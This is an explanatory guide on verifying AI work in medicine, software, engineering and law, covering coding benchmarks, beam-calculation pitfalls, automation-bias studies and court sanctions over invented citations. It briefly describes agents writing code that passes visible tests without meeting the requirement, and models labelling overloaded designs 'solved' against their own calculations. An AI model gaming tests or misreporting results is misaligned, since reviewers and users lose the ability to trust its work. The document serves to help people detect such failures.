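The overlap between the two plans gives a rough estimate of how many sound actions both missed. The doctor listed four and the model three, with two in common (counting the antibiotic as one action). Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by multiplying the sizes of two catches and dividing by the number of fish caught both times. The same method gives 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6 sound actions. The two plans together contain five, so one is probably missing. The estimate is crude with such short lists, and tends to be too low because doctors and models both list the obvious actions.

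The checklist shows the doctor that neither plan covers who will read the culture result, which the laboratory will report in a couple of days, so she sets herself a reminder.

She then checks the drugs. The record shows a kidney filtration rate of 28 last month, well below normal. According to her reference source, nitrofurantoin should be avoided at that level because too little of it reaches the urine. The model's choice, trimethoprim, is no better, since it can raise potassium dangerously in somebody with weak kidneys who takes lisinopril. Both plans would have looked fine to a reader because each contained a standard antibiotic at a normal dose. The doctor considers a single dose of fosfomycin instead, and looks it up in the same way. The note lists no known allergies, but an AI drafted it, so she asks the patient before prescribing the drug.

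## Checking engineering and software work

A developer can try new code on a copy of the program, an option doctors don't have with treatment plans. Automated tests then show within minutes whether the old features still work and whether the new one behaves as expected, but only in the cases somebody thought to test. Models are also relatively good at software work, and in DELEGATE-52 Python was the only domain in which most of them returned documents nearly intact.

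### What FrontierCode measures

Maintainers of open-source projects review proposed changes and decide whether to merge them into the main code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that estimates what a maintainer would decide. More than 20 maintainers built tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, and wrote the grading criteria. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change that failed one. Others, such as readability, earn marks, but failing them would not necessarily stop a merge.

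task score = 0 if the change fails any blocker, otherwise the weighted share of all criteria it meets

Hidden tests check what the code does, and a program checks that the change stays within set limits on files and size. A language model reviews the style. The agent's own tests must also fail on the old code, because a test that passes on faulty code hasn't detected the fault.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers than the previous version. Many of the criteria cover things a careful developer would do without being told. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the program and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. The new version also separates models that used to look similar. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on the previous version to 45.5% on this one, while Gemini 4 Argon fell from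 47.5% to 26.3%.

In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%, as Franzen reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The score can understate the share of changes that maintainers would merge, because a change that passes every blocker can still lose marks for style. At least 49.1% of Claude Fable 5.2's changes must therefore have passed, and if those changes earned 85% of the marks on average, the share would be 58%. Even then, about four changes in ten would need more work, and a reviewer could not tell which ones from the score.

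The standard is also stricter than ordinary practice. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition often found subtle problems in the merged version during its audits.

Paying for more computation does not always help. At its "high" setting, Fable cost an average of $6.72 per task. Opus 5.5 is half the price per token, but it cost $12.82 per task at its maximum setting for nearly the same score. Fable's maximum setting cost $44.70 and scored lower than the setting below it. Teams should compare the cost per acceptable change rather than the price per token.

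### Why maintainers reject code that passes its tests

One FrontierCode task requires a single function that prints every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. If somebody later changes the function so that warnings go to a log file, only the first line of these warnings will go there. A test that compares the program's output can't find this problem, because the current output is correct.

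METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes to three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

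Some of the rejected changes ignored the project's coding standards. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported problem. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many failures shifted from code that failed the tests to code that passed them but was of poor quality, which takes a human reader to notice.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure of one half does not describe current models. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a change after feedback. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the review easier to pass.

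OpenAI notes that developers often write a project's tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may also reject a different but valid solution. When a test fails, the reviewer should therefore check the test as well as the code.

### Do experienced developers work faster?

In METR's first productivity trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks from their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it had made them faster. METR (2026) reported in February on a larger follow-up trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

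| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned for the second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer estimates point to a saving, but neither rules out a small slowdown. METR considers them unreliable, mainly because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks with the largest savings. Lower pay also discouraged people from joining, and developers who did other work while an agent ran found it hard to report their time.

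The 2025 slowdown no longer applies, and experienced developers are probably faster with current agents, but these trials can't show by how much. They also measured only time, and some developers said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions. A team can learn more about its own work by recording how long changes take to pass review and how often someone has to redirect the agent.

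### Calculations and impossible designs

A structural engineer can't test each design by loading a finished building until it fails, so simulation is the nearest substitute. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) describes a benchmark that grades designs by running them in engineering software. But a simulation's accuracy depends on how accurately it describes the supports, loads and materials.

Research on using language models for engineering work is recent. In June 2025, *Investigating the Potential of Large Language Model-Based Router Multi-Agent Architectures* cited a review that had found no studies using language models directly for core engineering calculations.

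The leading models now do well on textbook problems. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 200 trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.0%, Claude Fable 5.1 86.0% and GPT-5.6 Luna 64.5%. In an earlier study, GPT-4 could answer only 14% of a set of statics questions from a civil engineering exam.

When the same models checked worked solutions, they found and located at least 90% of the planted errors, although the work was neatly typed and the errors were almost always in the first or second step. They were less reliable when a simulated student insisted that a correct solution was wrong and demanded to know where the mistake was. On problems they had solved themselves, Gemini 4 Argon rejected 1.6% of the correct solutions and GLM-5.3-Flash rejected half. Apostolakis and colleagues didn't ask a neutral question about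 the same solutions, so the pressure may not have caused all of these rejections. Even so, an engineer who uses a model as a checker should ask whether a calculation is right rather than where the mistake is.

Models can also calculate a limit correctly and then accept a design that exceeds it. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models problems about steel beams loaded beyond their collapse load. They asked for four quantities, one of which does not exist for a collapsed beam, and the models had to label each reply "solved" or "cannot solve". Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra rejected all 20 overloaded beams in the main test. Fable 5.1 rejected 15, Opus 5 rejected one and Opus 4.8 rejected none. When Yang and Wang asked for the collapse load separately, even the models that had rejected fewer than half of the beams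 calculated it almost exactly.

Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash together accepted 74 impossible beams and spinning disks. In 27 replies, the text stated or showed that the design exceeded its limit, but the label still read "solved". Another 29 gave answers that fitted a changed problem, such as one with a stronger section at a support. The remaining 18 showed no sign of a limit check. A person who reads the whole reply might notice the contradiction in the first 27, but software that reads only the label would pass the design on.

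The questions were partly at fault because they didn't specify which of two sections governed at the middle support. But Opus 5 still accepted 15 of the 20 beams after Yang and Wang specified the section and said the data were exact. Access to Python made no detectable difference. Asking about feasibility separately worked much better. Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 new impossible designs in one format that required a full answer, but rejected all 40 when asked only whether the load or speed was possible. The separate question also produced no false alarms on 40 valid designs.

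### Whole projects, drawings and building codes

An engineer may take dimensions from an architect's model, analyse the structure in another program and update the drawings in a third. *EngiWorld* (2026) tests agents on 1,301 tasks in 26 professional applications. The best of seven models scored 44.7 out of 100, and only 3.6% of runs succeeded on tasks that required coordination between programs. Some of those failures may reflect trouble operating the software more than poor engineering judgement, but they still leave the engineer with an unusable file.

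*PLE* (2026) comes closer to office work. Practising engineers wrote its 85 tasks as requests that a colleague or client might send, covering electrical, civil, structural and mechanical engineering. Each task comes with an average of 61 files, so the agent has to find the relevant facts before it can calculate anything. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and its twin Mythos 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch. That shows the models can do such work, but without a count of failures we can't tell how often they succeed.

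There is little evidence on how well models interpret drawings and building codes. *AECV-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can count objects, read text and reason about space in real floor plans. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on facts spread across several construction drawings. Both measure skills needed for a compliance check, but not the error rate of a finished design. For building codes, *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (2026) describes a test for Hong Kong that was still under development in October. Engineers should therefore treat a model's reading of a drawing or clause as unverified, even if the model does well on trusses.

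### Six kinds of error

The table gives examples of errors that can survive a check of the arithmetic. Nobody has established how common each is in design offices.

| Error | Example | What finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumption | Steel with a yield strength of 355 N/mm² in the calculation, but 275 N/mm² in the specification | Comparing the assumptions with the specification |
| Wrong unit | A floor load of 10 kN/m² treated as 10 kN/m on beams 3 m apart, which need 30 kN/m | Following the units and adding up the total load |
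| Missing load case | Load on both spans of a two-span beam, when load on one span alone bends that span more | Listing the load cases before calculating |
| Wrong code edition | A wind speed from an older code multiplied by a safety factor from the newer one | Opening the edition in force |
| Wrong boundary condition | Supports that prevent rotation in the calculation, but allow it in the building | Looking at the connection drawings |
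| Correct arithmetic on the wrong model | A bending check on a long, slender beam that would buckle sideways first | Listing the ways the structure could fail |

These categories overlap, because a wrong boundary condition also leads to correct arithmetic on the wrong model.

### A beam with the wrong ends

Suppose an engineer needs to choose the size of a 6 m beam carrying 10 kN/m and asks a model for the maximum bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends the beam. The beam is simply supported, meaning its ends rest on supports and can rotate.

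The total load is 60 kN, so each support carries 30 kN. At a distance x from one end, the moment is

M(x) = 30x − 10x²/2

At the middle, where x = 3 m, this gives 90 − 45 = 45 kNm, in agreement with the standard formula:

wL²/8 = 10 × 6²/8 = 45 kNm

Now suppose that the model assumes fixed ends, which cannot rotate. The largest moment is then at the supports:

wL²/12 = 10 × 6²/12 = 30 kNm

The answer is a third too low, even though the formula is real and the units and arithmetic are correct. If the 10 kN/m already includes the safety factors, a beam with a capacity of exactly 30 kNm would reach its limit at 6.7 kN/m, two thirds of the load it has to carry. The real beam would also sag five times as much as the fixed-end calculation predicts, as long as the material stays elastic.

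Several sensible checks miss this error. Both versions put 30 kN on each support, so the reactions balance the load. Doubling the span quadruples the moment in both. A structural analysis program will also give 30 kNm if the user models the ends as fixed.

The two cases differ in the moments at the ends of the beam. These must be zero in a simply supported beam, while the fixed-end calculation requires each connection to resist 30 kNm. The engineer can check the drawing to see whether the connections could provide that resistance, which they could not if the beam just sits on a wall.

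### A checking procedure

The engineer should check the assumptions before seeing any results. The model can list the supports, loads, units, materials and code editions it plans to use, and the engineer can compare the list with the drawings and the brief. In the beam example, reading "fixed at both ends" would be enough for the engineer to stop the job. This check comes first because the engineer who seals a design is responsible for its assumptions as well as its arithmetic, and because people are less inclined to question how a number was produced when it looks plausible.

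Even when the list of assumptions is correct, the calculation may not follow it, because models sometimes solve an altered version of the problem. The engineer therefore has to find each important assumption in the calculation itself. The engineer can also ask in a new session whether the design can carry its load, as Yang and Wang did. Their results suggest that asking this can expose impossible designs that a model accepts when it writes a full answer, but it won't show that a possible design is safe.

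The next step is to recalculate by an independent method, starting from the drawings rather than the model's input file. Using different software isn't enough. Yang and Wang calculated every collapse load by two methods, but both relied on the same reading of the middle support, and they note that agreement between the methods could not have exposed a mistake in that reading. Apostolakis and colleagues also solved every truss by two methods, then had a person compare the result with the source of the problem. A design office can similarly have a colleague work out the supports and loads without seeing the model's calculation. For a large structure, the colleague might check the total load and a few critical members by hand.

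Limiting cases are quick to check because the engineer knows the answer in advance. A load of zero should cause no bending, and the ends of a simply supported beam should have no moment. A load directly above one of its end supports should not bend the beam. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) found that Llama 3.3, an older open model, was reliable for loads within the span but much less so for loads at the supports or on an overhanging end. Current models are far better, but these positions remain good tests because the answers depend on the supports and not just on a memorised formula.

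The engineer then checks each clause the model cites against the code in force for that place and project, because amendments and local rules can change a factor without changing the clause number. Factors and loads should come from compatible editions, since a newer code may have moved part of the safety margin from one to the other. To find checks the model omitted, the engineer has to go through the code's requirements for that type of member, including deflection and buckling.

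Finally, the engineer or developer should write tests that the model hasn't seen, whether the code is a script or spreadsheet for engineering calculations or other software. They should base the tests on the requirement and keep them in a folder the agent can't open, because an agent that can read the tests may write code that passes them without meeting the wider requirement. For a bug fix, the developer should first confirm that the new test fails on the old code, as FrontierCode does, and then look for the same bug elsewhere. The developer still has to read the change for problems that tests can't detect, such as the split warning.

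For a script that sizes simply supported beams, one hidden test case could be an 8 m span under a uniform load of 5 kN/m. The correct maximum bending moment is 40 kNm, but a script that assumes fixed ends will return 26.7 kNm. If the script fails, the engineer should tell the agent that the beam's ends must be free to rotate but withhold the test's numbers, so that the same case can be used to check the corrected script.

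## Why expert reviewers miss errors

Most checks of a model's work depend on a person who has just read its confident answer, and reading it can change what that person believes. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads people to act on wrong advice and to miss problems that the system doesn't point out. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, and it affected doctors long before chatbots. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases.

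*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributed automation bias to limited attention. People are most likely to skip an independent check when they have a lot else to think about. Fluent writing may make the bias worse, but the studies reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* did not test this directly.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

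*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) reports a study of 46 physicians who work in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one alone, they saw the answer from CORA, a retrieval tool built on the open model Llama-4 Scout, and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

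Across 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Wrong advice from CORA accounts for only 17 of those 23 changes, because CORA had also given the right answer in the other six.

An average like this combines two kinds of behaviour, so Chanda and colleagues measured them separately:

relative AI reliance = wrong answers changed to CORA's right answer ÷ all cases where the physician was wrong and CORA was right = 110/171 = 64.3%

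relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ all cases where the physician was right and CORA was wrong = 31/48 = 64.6%

A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both. Somebody who copied every answer would score 100% and 0%, and somebody who ignored the tool would score 0% and 100%. Both measures changed greatly with the physicians' ratings of the citations:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
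|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians' resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% to 34.8% when a citation seemed to support it. Trusting a supported answer is usually sensible, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation, compared with 65.8% of the others. But a cited passage can discuss the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and the physicians did not reliably notice when this happened. Lawyers face the same problem when a cited case is real but doesn't support the point.

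The percentages for wrong advice come from only 23 and 25 decisions. Their 95% confidence intervals, 17–53% and 79–100%, don't overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but its true size is uncertain. A bigger problem is that nobody assigned the supporting citations at random. The physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer, and a physician already half persuaded may have judged a passage more generously. The study therefore doesn't prove that adding a citation makes physicians give in.

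The study also had no group of physicians who reconsidered their answers without AI. However, in the 44 decisions where the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, no physician then found the right answer. This suggests that a second look alone did little to correct errors, although those questions may have been unusually hard.

### What deliberately wrong advice does

Experiments can avoid the problem of self-rated support by controlling who sees wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

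Those physicians scored 14.0 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) and chose the right diagnosis 18.3 points less often. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If scores on those cases didn't change, diagnostic reasoning scores fell by about 28 points on the cases with flawed advice.

Experience gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

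| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists lost 37 points. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than others, and that people defer more as the output gets harder to check. These findings add to the case for sending a plan outside one's own field to a specialist.

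Studies of other professions have found similar effects. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) cites an experiment in which management consultants used AI on a task chosen to be just beyond its abilities. They finished faster than consultants without AI but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest.

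Reviewers may also feel confident while missing most errors. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes a simulation in which 20 primary-care doctors reviewed replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the AI drafts contained an error. The doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

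Experts who agree with an AI's wrong answer would sometimes have made the same mistake without it. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists saw 120 wrong predictions, and their final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction 93 times. In 81 of those cases, the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI, and only 12 had changed from right to wrong. In another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts abandoned a right judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. That rate includes assessments where the advice was right, so it understates how often wrong advice misled experts. The mammography figures are much worse, partly because they count only cases with wrong advice.

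Human review can also work well. *For the record* reports that clinicians' editing cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Such errors are probably easier to catch because they are frequent and often look odd on the page. A good language model makes fewer errors, and they are harder to see.

### Why rare errors slip through

Suppose a firm replaces a model that gets 10% of its outputs wrong with one that gets 2% wrong. The reviewer sees mostly good work, relaxes, and now catches 40% of the errors instead of 80%. These rates are invented, but they show how review can cancel part of a model's improvement:

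| Per 1,000 outputs | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 80 | 8 |
| Errors that escape | 20 (2%) | 12 (1.2%) |

The new model makes 80% fewer errors, but only 40% fewer get past the reviewer. The reviewer used to catch an error in every 12 or 13 outputs and now catches one in 125, so each check seems less worthwhile. Someone who judged the models by the number of errors caught would also think the new one makes a tenth as many errors as the old one, when it actually makes a fifth as many.

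Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research showing that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them. Fatigue probably makes this worse, because people can sustain attention for only so long. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often experts abandoned a correct judgement, but it made their resulting estimates less accurate. The dermatology session took only 20–30 minutes, so the physicians might resist wrong advice less at the end of a long shift.

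A reviewer can let rare errors through without being tired or careless. Lijo assumes that a reviewer who checks for V minutes finds an existing error with probability

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If an escaped error costs c minutes to deal with and a caught one costs R minutes to fix, checking stops being worthwhile below an error rate of

q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

Above that rate, the best checking time for an error rate q is κ × ln(q/q†). In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so q† is 0.85%. The two models in the illustration then give these results:

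| Error rate | Best checking time | Errors found | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% of outputs |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% of outputs |

The better model saves eight minutes per output, but exactly as many errors get past the reviewer. Making errors quicker to find would improve the finished work. If clear links to the sources cut κ from 5 minutes to 2, the escape rate would fall to 0.34%. The result depends on Lijo's detection formula and holds only approximately if the reviewer stops at the first error.

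Reviewers who overestimate the model check too little, as the delegation equations also predict. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer checking briefs based on company filings. When he told it that the drafting model made a tenth as many errors as it did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may respond less sharply, since the AI reviewer tended to check either everything or nothing.

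### Rejecting correct work

Reviewers also reject good work, which can do more damage than accepting bad work. In the dermatology study, physicians kept a wrong answer in 61 cases where CORA had the right one, and switched from a right answer to CORA's wrong one in 17. CORA alone would have been right in 87.5% of the decisions, while the physicians who used it were right in 82.6%. The physicians in NOHARM also left out many of the model's good suggestions.

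Experts can make this mistake even when they have worked out the answer beforehand. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), released in October, contains 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems that specialists contributed with their solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, working in OpenAI's Codex with web access, solved 49.

Astra's score looked lower at first because the graders had marked several more of its answers wrong for differing from the experts' answers. When the graders took these back to the experts, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the experts corrected their errors, Astra's answer was right every time. Without this check, Chandra and colleagues would have reported the experts' mistakes as the model's. The check can't expose a mistake that the expert and the model share, because their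 answers would match.

When errors are rare, a larger share of a human reviewer's objections are mistaken, as with a second model's flags. The education experts in *EduPanel* objected to 10% of correct outputs. If 2% of 1,000 outputs were wrong, reviewers with the experts' rates would object to about 9 of the 20 wrong outputs and 98 of the 980 correct ones.

Experts shouldn't defer to the model in every disagreement. Claude Opus 5.5 got one of the physics problems wrong because it took starting values from a relevant published paper instead of from the question. A reviewer who confirmed only that the paper was relevant would have missed the error. When an expert and a model disagree about something important, the expert should look for evidence that doesn't depend on either of them, such as a fresh calculation or the original record.

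### Which remedies work

*Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research which found that deciding before seeing the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. But the physicians in the dermatology study all answered first, and they still abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers when a citation seemed to support the wrong one. Writing down an answer first does at least let reviewers see when they are about to change their mind.

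Reviewers who answer before seeing the AI's advice may also do slightly worse when that advice is good. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with 70 clinicians and a customised GPT-4 in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who saw it second scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%. The three-point difference could be chance, but clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. GPT-4 alone did well on these cases, so the trial provides little evidence about resisting bad advice.

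Everett and colleagues also found that the AI tended to repeat the clinician's ideas. In a sample of cases where it received the clinician's answer first, its analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it answered first. Reviewers who write their own answer first should therefore keep it out of the prompt until the model has answered.

Hiding the advice until the reviewer asks for it is a weaker safeguard. The physicians in the Pakistani trial could choose whether to read the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Their scores still fell sharply when it was wrong.

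Explanations can improve accuracy without making people better at rejecting errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists each assessed 20 cases. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over working without AI, while the other two formats made no significant difference.

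Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning still followed its wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time, about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis (25.0–30.6%). Some of the benefit of seeing the reasoning probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The results still favoured showing the reasoning after adjustment for this difference. But Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

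The ranked list misled people most, and they followed a wrong first choice 63–80% of the time. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that showing doctors the model's reasoning did not reduce the harm from biased answers. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations help when they make checking the answer much easier than doing the task. A highlighted line in a laboratory report is therefore likely to help more than a persuasive paragraph.

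Showing reviewers how accurate the model is likely to be has better support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing the recommendation's likely accuracy, based on the average of ratings from three models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

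Qazi and colleagues tested both displays together, so their result doesn't show which one helped. The traffic light differs from a model's own stated confidence because it draws on other models' assessments. It may work less well on natural errors than on planted ones, since several models can make the same natural error.

The evidence for training in AI is weaker. The earlier trial shows that 20 hours of training is not enough to prevent large losses, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. The mammography results suggest that experience in the reviewer's own field helps more, though it takes years to acquire.

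Reviewers can measure how much they miss if somebody plants errors in drafts before the review. The simulation with patient messages used seeded errors this way, but that doesn't show that they keep reviewers alert. They might, because a long run of good output builds trust, as the first ten mammograms were meant to do. A reviewer who catches 8 of 20 seeded errors has a true detection rate somewhere between roughly 19% and 64%. That range is wide, but it is enough to correct a reviewer who believes they catch nearly everything. Whoever plants the errors needs to keep a list and remove them before anyone uses the work.

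A second reader helps most if they miss different errors from the first. Someone who knows a colleague has already approved the draft may check it less carefully, so the second reader should see the task and the sources, but not the first reader's verdict.

AI reviewers can help find many errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published papers. People confirmed 263 of them, more than four per paper, although many were minor. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, and combining the systems could produce many of them.

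All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in AI reviews of clinical notes. When comparing a faulty note with a clean version, eight basic reviewer designs scored 79–94% if the fault was an added or altered fact, but only 50–63% if it was an omission (chance is 50%). Two improved methods caught only 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with omissions. Doctors in the patient-message simulation caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. A second model can therefore do much of the search for false statements, leaving the human reader more time to check the sources for what the draft left out.

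## Who answers for the work

Even careful reviewers miss errors, but under professional rules a person is still responsible for the result. Lawyers are responsible for what they sign, and doctors for the care a patient receives. Licensed engineers are responsible for directing the work as well as checking it, which makes their duty the hardest to reconcile with delegation.

### Lawyers

Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it. Judges assess that inquiry by an objective standard, as of the time of signing, so an honest belief that the citations were real is no defence.

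The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is advisory, applies the general rules of conduct to these tools. Under it, lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of what their tool can and cannot do, correct false statements they have made to a court, and supervise the colleagues and assistants who use AI. Managers must set clear policies. The amount of checking depends on the tool and the task (Vaquill AI, 2026), so an internal summary may need less checking than a brief.

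Courts are much stricter about filings. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026), writing for the Fifth Circuit, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for a reply brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. The lawyer, who was the only one to sign the brief, first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not admit using AI until the judges asked directly. The judges looked up the case summaries on the free databases she named, found none of the quotations, and wrote that a more candid answer would probably have led to a lighter penalty.

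In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit had appointed a lawyer to represent a man appealing his sentence. The lawyer had an assistant upload documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, then spent six hours working on the draft it produced. The brief's file name was still "CoCounsel Skill Results". He promptly admitted everything and had a clean record over 40 years, but the court refused to pay him, removed him from the appeal and sent its opinion to the officials who could discipline him. It also found that he or another lawyer, rather than "staff", should have supervised the AI's draft.

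Lawyers who disclose AI errors quickly sometimes avoid any penalty. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware declined to sanction a lawyer who had reported his AI errors early and taken full responsibility. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, by contrast, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. According to Vaquill AI, the court thought a lesser sanction might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they first asked to correct the filing.

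English courts reach similar results through lawyers' duties to the court. The High Court dealt with two cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). In one, a barrister had drafted a claim citing five cases that did not exist, and the solicitor who instructed her had not caught them. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research. The judges referred all three lawyers to their regulators. They found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but did not start any, partly because of questions about how others had trained and supervised her.

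Under the same judgment, heads of chambers and law-firm partners must take "practical and effective measures" to make sure everyone understands their duties, and in future cases the court will ask whether they took them, New Law Journal (2025) reported. In a 2026 consultation, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on court procedure in England and Wales, proposed no general duty to declare AI use in documents for which a named lawyer takes responsibility. It did propose that trial witness statements include a declaration that AI had not generated the evidence.

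### Drafter, signatory and supervisor

Out-of-state lawyers in US courts usually need to be sponsored by a lawyer admitted to that court, called local counsel. When an out-of-state lawyer cites invented cases in a filing, the judge has to decide how much to blame the local counsel, who may never have opened the document.

In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over a brief that cited invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but did not fine the third, local counsel who had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

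A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi was less forgiving in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, the contract dispute in which both sides had cited nonexistent cases. Her order describes a local lawyer who had let his out-of-state colleague add his signature to filings he had not read. He had not received the faulty briefs before his colleague filed them. He apologised and reported himself to the state bar. The judge accepted that he had been careless but not dishonest, but still fined him $1,000, removed him from the case and referred him for discipline.

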